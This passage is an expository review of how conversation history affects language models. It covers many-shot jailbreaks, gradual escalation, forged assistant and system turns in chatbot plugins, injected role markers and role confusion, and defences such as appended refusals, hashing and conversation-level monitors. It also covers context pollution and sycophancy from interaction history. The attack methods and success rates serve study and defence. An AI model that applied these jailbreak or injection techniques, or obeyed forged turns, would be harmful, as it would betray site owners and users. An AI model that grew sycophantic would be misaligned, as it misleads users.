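Unlike a researcher who plants an error in a conversation, an attacker gains from the model's mistake and will look for the history that misleads the model most. Security researchers measure how well such attacks work by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants.

### Hundreds of harmful examples

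In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues placed up to several hundred invented exchanges before a harmful question. In each exchange, an assistant answered a question it should have refused. Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, did not comply after five examples but did so consistently after 256. On a questionnaire about malevolent traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to elicit malevolent answers from all five models tested, including GPT-4.

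The likelihood of a harmful reply followed a power law. If n is the number of examples, then

average of −log P(harmful reply | n examples) = C × n^(−α) + K

C determines how unlikely the reply is at the start, α determines how quickly more examples make it likelier, and K limits how likely it can become, however many examples are added. With the invented values C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, a typical harmful reply has a probability of 0.03% after 1 example, 2% after 4, 14% after 16, 37% after 64 and 61% after 256.

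If C doubled, the attacker would need four times as many examples to reach the same probability. The attack would take longer to prepare but would still work, as long as the examples fit in the model's input. A lasting defence would have to bring α close to zero. Ordinary safety training didn't reduce α, and fine-tuning against the attack also failed once there were enough examples.

Anil and colleagues found the same kind of law in harmless in-context learning. On tests of logic, trivia and common sense, more worked examples made the expected answer more likely. The Bayesian formula that predicts when a model's behaviour flips also starts from this law. Ackerman and Panickssery later replicated the law for harmful examples in Llama 3.1 8B. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from examples, which made them easier to attack.

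The examples did not have to cover the subject of the final question. When that question called for deception, a mix of examples from every other category of harm worked about as well as examples of deception, but examples of discrimination alone did not work. A Bayesian would expect this, because an assistant that answers every kind of harmful question will probably answer the next one, while one that produces only discriminatory text might still refuse to deceive.

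Changing the examples' language or role labels altered C but had little effect on α, and tended to make the attack stronger. So the attack apparently doesn't depend on the model treating the earlier replies as its own.

### One refusal at the end

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, propose a defence that needs no training. The software adds one fixed example of a harmful request and a refusal after the user's message, before the model replies. They also tested the defence against gradual escalation, in which the attacker approaches a harmful request in small steps. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

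| Model | Many examples, no defence | Many examples, with defence | Gradual escalation, no defence | Gradual escalation, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | 77.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% | 48.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% | 57.0% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues label these as results with 32 examples. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Llama peaks at 63.5% with 64 examples, and Qwen's rate is 22% with 32 examples and rises steadily to 39.5% with more. The defence held up whichever labelling is correct, because attack success rates stayed at or below about 4% with up to 256 examples.

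The position of the refusal mattered much more than its presence. Placing it before the harmful examples reduced Llama's rate only from 63.5% to 58.0%, compared with 42.5% in the middle and 4.2% at the end. These results don't fit a simple running total of examples, in which one refusal could not cancel dozens of harmful replies and its position would make no difference. Chen and colleagues argue that safety training makes a refusal a much stronger signal than a harmful example. That might explain why one refusal is enough, but not why it does so little at the start. The models also seem to give extra weight to whatever comes last.

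The model did not write the added refusal either, so the defence, like the attack, relies on the model following earlier replies in the history. Neither would affect a model that ignored all examples.

The side effects were small. On one test of excessive caution, Llama refused 9.2% of harmless requests, up from 9.0%, whereas a defence based on fine-tuning raised the rate to 28%. Llama's average score on general and long-input tasks fell from 33.9 to 33.6. But the tests of caution used short standalone questions, so they don't show whether the model would refuse a legitimate question at the end of a long conversation about, say, medication.

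The main experiments also didn't include an attacker who knew about the defence and adapted to it. Defences often look strongest before anyone has tried to get around them, so the exact zeros warrant some caution, particularly because they appear for two different multi-turn attacks, on two sets of requests, in all four models.

### Small steps towards a harmful request

Suppose a shop's chatbot is allowed to give discounts of up to 10%. A customer asks for 4%, then 6%, then 8%, and keeps going. The chatbot stops at 10% if it compares each request with the shop's rule, but if it compares each request with the discount it just granted, no request stands out as the place to stop because each is only two points higher.

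Gradual escalation works in the same way. The first messages are harmless, and each later message asks for slightly more than the model has already provided. The earlier conversation makes the new request look innocent, and the model's own replies serve as precedents. The attacker may never have to state the harmful aim in full, because a short follow-up can refer to what the model has written. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) suggests that the model complies because no message is explicitly harmful, so it continues to treat the conversation as benign. One defence developed on single harmful messages did not generalise to these conversations.

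According to *M2S* (2025), human attackers in 2024 succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests over several turns, against defences that had kept the success rate of automated single-message attacks below 10%. The comparison changes both the attacker and the number of turns, and a skilled person might also have written better single messages than the software did.

Automated versions have improved since. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% within five turns, compared with 35% for a single message. In Chen and colleagues' tests without a defence, gradual escalation succeeded far more often than many-shot jailbreaks on the two larger models. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, gradual escalation succeeded every time on GPT-4o and 89% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the many-shot attack succeeded about 10% of the time on each. A model's resistance to one kind of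 bad history is therefore poor evidence that it will resist another.

### Many turns or many tries?

An attacker who sends five messages also gets five chances. If each attempt succeeded independently 35% of the time, at least one of five would succeed with a probability of

1 − 0.65⁵ = 88%

This is slightly more than the 86% that *AutoAdv* achieved in five turns. So the difference between 35% and 86% doesn't by itself show that a conversation weakens the model.

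But requests vary in difficulty. If a request has a success probability of p per attempt, the chance of at least one success in k separate attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If the model always gave in to 35% of requests and never to the others, the average for one attempt would still be 35%, but further attempts would add nothing. Depending on how difficulty varies, five separate attempts would succeed on between 35% of requests (this case) and 88% (if all were equally difficult). The observed 86% is so close to the top of this range that the conversation probably did contribute something.

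The shape of the curve also can't show whether a smooth rise in success over more turns comes from the growing history or just from more chances. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which attackers tried each request many times, independently. The negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power law in the number of attempts, much as it does with the number of examples in a many-shot jailbreak.

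*MultiBreak* (2026) compared multi-turn conversations with single adversarial messages that had the same harmful aims. Counting only the first attempt, the conversations jailbroke models more often. However, the benchmark grouped the conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak had needed, so they had apparently all worked at least once before, which would bias the comparison in their favour.

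*MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that few studies have compared multi-turn attacks with other conditions held fixed. It compares attackers who work through a list of strategies with those who repeatedly sample from one, and concludes that progress depends on how attackers search as well as on inventing new attacks.

A fair test would give both attackers the same number of messages and let them read each reply before writing the next message. One attacker would continue a single conversation, while the other would start a new conversation for each message. Both would learn the same amount about the model, so any difference in their success would come from the conversation history the model receives.

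Developers report their own multi-turn misuse tests in system cards, which they publish with new models. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It also reports that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 over several turns and did better on a new set of multi-turn tests about elections. On claude.ai, safety instructions in the system message improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests, both in single messages and in conversations. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance and found the model's overall performance comparable to Sonnet 4.6's.

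These summaries show whether a new model is better or worse than an older one, but not how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

### Replies the model never wrote

The application supplies the whole history with every new message, so the model has no original to compare with a reply that someone has changed. It could in principle estimate how likely it would have been to write a given reply, and a low probability can raise suspicion. But this can't prove who wrote the reply, because a model's text varies enough that an unusual reply may be genuine, and a forger can imitate the model's style.

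In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into the assistant's turns that contradicted a model's stable preferences on trivial matters, such as whether it prefers small or big-budget video games. When asked whether the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on their form, and never disowned text it had written. When the forgery was a complete earlier reply, the model returned to its usual preference in 28% of cases without recognising the forgery.

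Whether an outsider can forge a turn depends on the software around the model. ChatGPT and Claude's own app don't let users insert invented turns, but many chatbots on ordinary websites do. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 chatbot plugins found on more than 10,000 websites. In eight of them, used by about 8,000 sites, the visitor's browser sends the conversation history with each new message, and the plugin accepts it without checking whether anyone has altered it.

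A visitor can therefore rewrite the assistant's earlier replies. Seven of the eight plugins also accept invented system messages, which carry the site owner's authority. None of the eight showed the forged messages in the owner's dashboard, so an owner who read the logs would not have noticed an attack.

Kaya and colleagues tested 300 live chatbots that used the most popular plugin. Asking a chatbot to reveal its hidden system message worked 1% of the time, compared with 56% with a forged system message and 55% with a forged assistant message. These figures exaggerate the effect of forgery somewhat, because the forged message contained an instruction that the plain request lacked.

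Their laboratory tests separated the two effects by giving 11 commercial models the same hostile instruction, either in a forged assistant turn or in the user's own message. They ran each combination ten times. The chatbots were supposed to sell water bottles. Some had a loose system message, and others had a stricter one that forbade unrelated tasks.

| Attacker's aim | System message | Success with forged assistant turn | Success with user's own message |
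|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system message | Loose | 41% | 28% |
| Reveal the system message | Strict | 38% | 0% |
| Make the chatbot write code | Loose | 59% | 10% |
| Make the chatbot write code | Strict | 38% | 0% |
| Misuse a notification tool | Loose | 48% | 37% |
| Misuse a notification tool | Strict | 67% | 38% |

Kaya and colleagues estimate that forgery makes such attacks three to eight times as successful. The strict system message blocked every attack with the first two aims when the attacker could write only as a user, but a forged turn got past it more than a third of the time. The system message did not help against misuse of the tool.

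A forged system message was even more effective than a forged assistant turn in the five OpenAI models, the only models tested that accept several system messages in one conversation. When the owner's system message was loose, a forged system message made these models write code in 98% of runs, compared with 52% for a forged assistant turn and 0% for a user message.

The last column suggests that models have learned fairly well to rank system messages above user messages. But their training relies on the role markers being accurate. When software lets attackers choose the marker, the model's obedience to system messages helps them.

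### Who seems to be speaking

An attacker who can't alter the history may still get text into it through a document, a web page or a customer review. Fifteen of the 17 plugins collect text from the website for the chatbot to use, including text written by visitors. Kaya and colleagues sampled 100 online shops and found 13 whose chatbots repeated details from customer reviews.

The plugins label this text in different ways. In simulations with a loose system message, a hostile review could make the chatbot search for a competitor's product and display the results. This happened in 41% of runs when the software added the review to the system message, and in 13% when the review came as tool output, which should carry the least authority.

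Attackers can also put false role markers inside the injected text, so that the tool output seems to have ended and someone with more authority seems to be speaking. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested this on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Forged markers raised the average attack success rate from 5% to 32% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs in areas such as banking and travel booking, and from 15% to 46% on InjecAgent, a similar test. When the attack used forged markers to invent a whole conversation in which the user appears to approve the harmful action, the rate on InjecAgent was 52%.

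Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that attackers don't need to forge markers, because models infer who is speaking mainly from how the text sounds. To test this, they placed identical passages of ordinary web text between the markers of five roles: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's private reasoning. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Since the text was the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

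In a real conversation about gardening, the classifier assigned the model's reasoning to the reasoning role with an average probability of 85%. The average was 83% without any markers and 85% when the researchers marked the entire conversation as user text. In a larger test with 200 conversations and four open models, they marked user messages as tool output. The classifier still gave the user role an average probability of 76 to 88%, depending on the model, and the tool role at most 20%.

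The confusion also affected what models did. Ye and colleagues added invented reasoning, written in a model's typical style, to harmful requests. Six models that had refused almost all such requests then complied about 60% of the time on average, although the GPT-5 models complied less often (17 to 52%) than the others. Absurd arguments worked nearly as well as plausible ones. When another model rewrote the invented reasoning in a different style but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%, so the models were evidently responding much more to style than to logic.

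To test prompt injection in agents, the researchers varied the text introducing a fixed command to send out a secret file. Some versions stated that the command came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed more often when the classifier attributed the command more strongly to the user, from 2% of attempts in the group with the weakest attribution to 70% in the group with the strongest. This is good evidence that perceived authorship predicts obedience, but weaker evidence that it causes obedience, because the introductions may also have differed in how persuasive they were.

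Newer models may also be vulnerable to simple declarations. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, reports better resistance to prompt injection, but lists Mythos 5.1's acceptance of unverifiable claims of authorisation as a relative weakness.

Role markers clearly influence what models do, even if style can override them. The behavioural evidence therefore doesn't support Ye and colleagues' stronger claim that, to a model, sounding like a role is "indistinguishable from being one". In Chang and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, adding the model's own role markers to an injected command raised the attack's success rate against gpt-oss-120b from 0.3% to 51%. Ye and colleagues used their classifier on four models, including this one. Kaya and colleagues' hostile review also did much less harm when the software marked it as tool output.

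Software should label text correctly because the markers have an effect, but it can't rely on the labels alone as a defence.

### Checks outside the model

Unlike the model, software can keep its own copy of the conversation. The simplest method is to store the history on the server and accept only the newest message from the browser. Another is to add a digital signature to each genuine message, so the server can reject any message without a valid one. After Kaya and colleagues reported the problem, the maker of the most popular plugin moved the history to its server. The maker of another said that some uses of its plugin depend on changing earlier messages, and added only a warning in the logs. Such uses might include the sample replies that developers write to set a format, which a strict check could also reject.

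A third method uses a hash function, which turns a text into a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The server computes the code after each turn and compares it with the code of the history it is about to send to the model. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, tested this check on conversations whose stored history they had altered. For each model, it caught all 126 alterations and raised no false alarms. The method detects any change by design, whichever model is in use, so the test mainly confirms that the software worked.

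A match shows only that the history is the one the server stored. If a user states the wrong cone formula and the model accepts it, the server stores both messages correctly and the check passes. The check also passes in a gradual escalation, because the user really sent every message and the model wrote every reply. A many-shot jailbreak passes too if the attacker puts the whole invented dialogue into one genuine user message.

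An attacker can also split a false claim into several fragments. Giovanny and colleagues built 120 conversations that introduced a false premise this way, with each fragment harmless by itself and from a source that the checks accepted. No check flagged any of them. The models adopted the premise in fewer than half of the cases, and the rate varied widely between models and between ways of splitting the premise. The attack is therefore unreliable, but a check on individual messages can't detect it.

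Removing role markers from documents and tool output is another sensible precaution. A filter can stop exact copies of a model's markers, but Chang and colleagues found this insufficient because attacks with slightly altered markers still succeeded more often than plain ones. Filtering would also leave the style of the text unchanged, and Ye and colleagues' classifier hardly needed the markers to assign a role.

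Filters that look for suspicious instructions often block legitimate use. In Giovanny and colleagues' comparison, four well-known defences flagged 35 to 50% of harmless conversations. A crude rule that refused anything resembling an override reduced the adoption of false premises to 2.4%, but it refused between a third and all of the harmless messages, depending on the test.

Models did better under a design that takes instructions only from a verified system channel and presents everything else as data. They adopted at most 1.2% of hostile instructions, with no false alarms or loss of useful work. But when the researchers reworded the hostile instructions so they no longer looked like instructions, models adopted 48 to 50% of them.

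A monitor has to consider the whole conversation to catch gradual escalation or a premise split into fragments. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) makes this argument for jailbreak detectors, since a score for one message can't capture an intention spread over many. Such monitors can still misjudge harmless conversations that develop in the same way as attacks. For example, a student who moves from general chemistry to the hazards of particular substances also asks for a little more each time. Giovanny and colleagues cite a detector that separated attacks from normal use almost perfectly in evaluation, but produced near-certain false alarms on ordinary conversations that followed a similar course.

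## Records of real conversations, and tests that remove the history

In most experiments so far, researchers or attackers wrote the misleading history, so the results can't show how often earlier turns cause trouble in ordinary use. Records of real conversations are better evidence of that. Researchers can also take a recorded conversation, remove part of its history and have a model reply again. Comparing the quality of the two replies shows whether the removed turns hurt or helped.

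### How much history real requests need

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on 350 conversations. Of these, 200 came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 150 from ShareLM, which combines conversations with several chatbots. Each had five to ten exchanges on subjects such as mathematics, programming, business or creative writing.

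Qwen3 4B, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-5.2 each wrote new replies to every user message after the first, once with the full history and once with each of four reduced versions. GPT-5 then compared each reduced-history reply with the full-history one, in random order, and chose the better one or declared a tie. It judged both quality and whether the reply stayed on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of these verdicts and agreed with 74 on quality and 75 on topic.

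| What the model saw before the current message | Quality held up | Stayed on topic |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages, with a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 models | 4 of 4 |
| Only the previous user message and reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All user messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Summaries often did better than the full replies and used about an eighth of the context. They also made the new replies about 25% shorter, because models repeated less of what they had written before. However, the standard for holding up was generous, since a reduced history could pass even if it lost more often than it won, as long as the confidence intervals of the two win rates were no more than 10 percentage points apart.

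GPT-5 also sorted the user messages by how much they depended on the conversation. Of these, 36.4% were self-contained, such as a request to describe a film that Christopher Nolan never made. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback on an earlier reply, and 33.1% referred to the conversation without giving concrete feedback, as in "Reflect on your response". Nearly two thirds of the messages depended on something earlier, which explains why deleting all the earlier conversation made the replies worse.

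The good result from keeping only the previous exchange is more surprising, because in a separate count by Claude Haiku 4.5, only 40% of user messages referred to nothing older than that exchange. Perhaps the latest reply usually included what the model needed from earlier turns, as the newest version of a program includes the earlier changes.

In the main test, the earlier replies came from the chatbot the user had originally talked to. When Huang and colleagues let each model build up a history of its own replies, the DeepSeek and GPT-OSS models did better without those replies, while Qwen3 4B and GPT-5.2 still did better with them.

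### Context pollution

In one of the recorded conversations, a user wanted code to plot a table of data with UMAP, a method that arranges complex data on a flat map. GPT-5.2 wrote the code and set the measure of distance between data points to "jaccard". The user later asked for t-SNE, a different method for the same purpose. The model copied the "jaccard" setting into the new code, but according to Huang and colleagues, that setting is incompatible with the t-SNE software. When the model couldn't see its earlier replies, it wrote standard t-SNE code without the setting. The judge gave the t-SNE code with the copied setting 3 out of 10 and the standard code 8.

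Huang and colleagues call this context pollution, meaning that errors, made-up details or stylistic habits in a model's earlier replies spread to later ones. In another case, Qwen3 4B wrote a paper on child narrators that wrongly included *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, then repeated the mistake in a new abstract, even though the user's text for that abstract mentioned neither book.

To estimate how common the problem is, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine 729 replies by GPT-5.2. Haiku flagged pollution in 14.3% of the replies and in 39% of the 150 conversations. The most common kind was continuing with an earlier task or assumption after the user had asked for something else. These rates are rough, since a small model did the labelling and the researchers checked only some of its labels.

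They also tested whether the length of the history caused the pollution. For 96 polluted replies of the three most common kinds, they replaced all earlier assistant messages with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 reply again. Haiku detected no pollution in any of the new replies, so length alone is an unlikely cause. This evidence is probably weaker than it appears, because some of the replies might also have been free of pollution on a second attempt with the original history.

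### A filter for old replies

Huang and colleagues used their data to build a filter that decides, for each new message, whether the model should see its earlier replies. A classifier first estimates P, the probability that the judge would prefer the reply written with the full history. Its inputs are the position in the conversation, the length of the history, the type of request, and numerical representations of the message and the history. The software then calculates

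score = P − λ × (length of the earlier replies / average length)

and keeps the replies if the score reaches a set threshold. A higher λ makes the filter drop long histories more readily.

With GPT-5.2, the filter kept over 99% of the full history's performance while using 87% of its tokens, a small saving compared with the one-sentence summaries. The filter can only keep all the replies or drop them all, and its classifier is weak, with an F1 score of 0.61 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). The filter still worked on the other three models without retraining, so the researchers conclude that the need for old replies depends more on the conversation than on the model.

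### Two weeks of conversation with one user

The judge in these tests rewarded helpful, focused replies, so the tests might have missed a model becoming too agreeable. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 US college students each used one continuous chat with GPT 4.1 Mini for their everyday questions. They sent an average of 90 messages each, and a typical history was about 34,000 tokens long.

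The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?". In all ten, forum members had judged the person to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

Each model answered in three conditions: with no history, with a student's real conversations, and with a memory profile, which is a short description of the student that a model extracted from those conversations. The table shows changes in percentage points.

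| Model | Sycophantic replies without history | Change with real conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |

The students' earlier chats had no bearing on who was at fault in the dilemmas, so these increases are a form of over-trust. Some of the effect had nothing to do with the student, since unrelated conversations of the same length, from a collection of artificial chats, also raised the rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

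Replacing the history with a summary can make a model agree with the user more. In three of the five models, a short memory profile increased agreement much more than the long conversations it was drawn from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise the reply, which came with the profile, may be partly responsible. The content of the profile may also matter. It describes the user, which may make a model more likely to agree with them, whereas the summaries in Huang and colleagues' test recorded what the assistant had written.

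The students also rated how closely short explanations of political topics matched their own views. For the two models tested, having the history made no significant difference to the match overall, but the match improved when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics. This kind of sycophancy therefore seems to depend on relevant information, while agreement in the dilemmas often rose without it.

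### Editing one reply at a time

The replay study by Li and colleagues also gives an idea of how precise a filter would have to be. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, neutral replies rescued 50.9% of failed conversations and spoiled 14.7% of successful ones. If f is the share of conversations that fail with the full history, removal pays off when

0.509 × f > 0.147 × (1 − f)

which means when f is above about 22%. In this study f was 31%, and the net gain was nearly 6 percentage points. A model that failed only one conversation in ten would lose by the same policy, assuming that the two rates stayed the same. The effect also differed between models. Four of the five improved on average, but DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.149 on the 0-to-1 scale, which counts against the idea that the need for old replies depends mostly on the conversation.

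Li and colleagues replaced single replies in 237 failed or weakened conversations, each time having the model generate its later replies again. In 151 of the conversations (64%), at least one replacement improved the result, and in 100 of those more than one did. Among the 157 conversations with a right-or-wrong answer, changing one reply could turn 76 from failure to success.

These figures are close to an upper limit for a filter that removes one reply, because the researchers saw the result of every replacement and counted the best one. A working filter would have to choose which reply to remove before seeing the results. The user's later messages also stayed the same, although a real user might have responded differently to a different reply.

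### A verified summary over 100 turns

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, compared full histories with shorter ones in two experiments. The first used 48 school mathematics problems whose details arrived over four to nine messages. GPT-4o mini solved 69% of them when it could see its own earlier replies and 90% when it saw only the user's messages. Mistral 7B solved 6% with its replies and 35% without them. Llama 4 Scout also did better without its replies, but the difference was not significant.

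The second experiment used dialogues of 100 turns about a changing situation, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Each user message reported events and asked a question. One message might report that warehouse B had received 40 crates of a part, and the next might ask how many it now held. A program calculated the correct answers. The model received either the whole conversation or only the current message and a summary of the situation, which was always correct because the same program wrote it. Şenol matched the difficulty of the questions to each model's ability, so the scores can't be used to rank the models.

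| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | Verified summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

In dialogues that stayed easy throughout, accuracy after turn 20 was 10 to 14% with the full history and 82 to 86% with the summary, so harder questions don't explain the drop in accuracy.

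Besides removing old replies, however, the summary shortened the input and did all the bookkeeping. Şenol notes that the experiment can't separate these effects and that a model's own summaries would probably do less well. If a model updated the summary itself and made a mistake in 1% of updates, the chance of a flawless summary after 100 turns would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The summary would then present any error to the model as an established fact.

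The failure was also hard to notice without knowing the answers. As GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, its repeated attempts at the same question became slightly more alike in wording, and their logical coherence hardly changed. Software that waited for answers to vary more or become less coherent before clearing the history would usually act too late.

### What developers report about long conversations

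In August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions their intent, but after many more messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI said that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. It did not say how often this happened, or whether the conversation's length or its content caused it.

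In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that it had built a test from long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail in them. It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations.

The next update addressed the opposite problem, where a model may overlook earlier turns that matter. A request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something else after signs of distress. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), new training and policies raised safe responses in long conversations by 50% where the risk was suicide or self-harm, and by 16% where it was harm to others. The company gave no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI's later safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes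 the model as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the danger emerges from the broader context.

OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another. A specially trained model writes the notes, which the system keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious concerns. They scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistake in a note puts a false claim in the history of the next conversation.

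Anthropic tests whether a model can recover from bad replies earlier in a conversation. It takes real conversations between users and older Claude models, which the users shared through the feedback button, and has a newer model continue them as if it had written the earlier replies. In conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for the older Opus 4.1.

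The results for sycophancy were much worse. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not filtered this broad set of conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better score to training that emphasised pushback, which users can find excessive.

### Removal or teaching

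Removing history takes little compute and needs no access to the model's weights, so a developer can apply it to any model. It can also work without a perfect summary. In *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026), one component condensed the conversation and another decided what to keep. In tests with 13 models, this reduced token use by up to 72% in ten-turn dialogues and kept accuracy the same or improved it.

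The difficulty is that simple rules for removal remove the wrong things. In the gravel conversation, the model should drop the user's cone formula and keep the request for litres:

| What the model sees at turn 8 | Wrong formula | Request for litres |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Kept, with the model's worked answer | Kept |
| User messages only | Kept | Kept |
| The previous exchange only | Lost | Lost |
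| Nothing | Lost | Lost |

None of these rules keeps and removes the right parts of the conversation. Leaving out the assistant's replies removes the worked answer but leaves the formula, which came from the user. A filter that kept the litres and dropped the formula would need to apply some geometry, which is the same judgement the model needs to discount the formula by itself. If the filter succeeded, the model could also no longer tell the user that their figure for the sand heap was wrong.

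Average scores can also hide rare but serious losses. If one conversation in a thousand mentions a nut allergy that matters later, a model that forgets the allergy would have hardly any change in its win rate over 350 conversations. The same is true of the warning signs that OpenAI now tries to preserve.

A model trained to discount earlier conversation still has the whole record, so it can select what is relevant after it receives the question. Anthropic has tried this for relationship advice. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), the company used an automatic classifier to examine about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. The classifier found sycophancy in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of the others. Anthropic built artificial scenarios from the patterns of pushback it had found and trained new models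 on them, with another copy of Claude grading the replies.

When newer models continued real conversations in which older ones had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it also improved on other subjects. Much else had changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the new data caused the improvement. Teaching a model to disregard earlier conversation also takes longer than removing the history, can be done only by those who can train the model, and can make the model push back too much, as Haiku 4.5 did.

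Developers could combine the two approaches. Huang and colleagues propose keeping short summaries in the model's context and storing the full messages elsewhere, where the model can retrieve them when needed. This would avoid permanent loss, but the model would have to detect that something is missing. A request for a cake recipe does not indicate that the user mentioned an allergy while planning a trip, so the summary would have to include the allergy from the start.

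## Measurements inside the network

When a model uses an outdated value, researchers with access to its weights can examine the network as it processes the conversation to find out whether the model had lost the current value or had kept it but failed to choose it. The reply alone doesn't show which happened.

### Activations, attention and interventions

At each layer, a network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Attention moves information between tokens. At each position, the network scores all the earlier tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the most information from the tokens with the largest weights. Many attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights.

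Classifiers that read activations, like the one Ye and colleagues used to measure role confusion, are called probes. A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. Similarly, heavy attention to an old reply just before a mistake may not have caused it. To test for a cause, researchers change an activation or block attention to a passage and observe whether the reply changes. They also need to make a comparable change elsewhere, because almost any damage to a network can alter its output.

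### Attention to earlier replies

*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that play games, shop online and carry out household tasks in simulation. It found that tokens in a new reply attended unusually strongly to tokens at similar positions in earlier replies. The tenth token, for example, attended strongly to tokens around the tenth position. The paper calls this diagonal attention because it appears as diagonal lines on a chart of attention weights. As the history grew, attention to earlier replies rose steadily, while attention to user messages stayed about the same.

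The researchers link this pattern to conversational inertia, their name for a model's tendency to imitate its earlier replies as if they were worked examples. They compared two models:

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to earlier replies | 7.1% | 9.0% |
| Diagonal attention | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Repeated the last action in a maze | 17% | 22% |
| Repeated the last action in a crafting game | 6% | 28% |

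Qwen has more diagonal attention and repeats itself more, but two models are little evidence of a link. In both models, diagonal attention makes up just over a fifth of all attention to earlier replies, so Qwen may repeat itself more because it attends more to its old replies in general. The agents' replies also share a layout, a thought followed by an action, so matching positions may hold the same kind of word even if the model copies nothing.

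In another test, Wan and colleagues started an agent from the same square of a maze after either four sensible moves or four moves back and forth. After the back-and-forth moves, an agent that always saw its last six exchanges reached the goal in 3% of attempts. The rate was 33% when the software cut the history to the latest exchange each time it reached twelve exchanges. The four original moves soon left the six-exchange window, but by then the agent had probably continued the back-and-forth pattern itself.

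The maze test shows that earlier moves influence later ones. But the researchers changed the text and not the attention weights, so the test can't show that diagonal attention carries the influence, and they don't claim to have proved that it does. Their best further evidence is that training with Context Preference Learning reduced diagonal attention more than other attention to earlier replies.

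### Append, select, deploy

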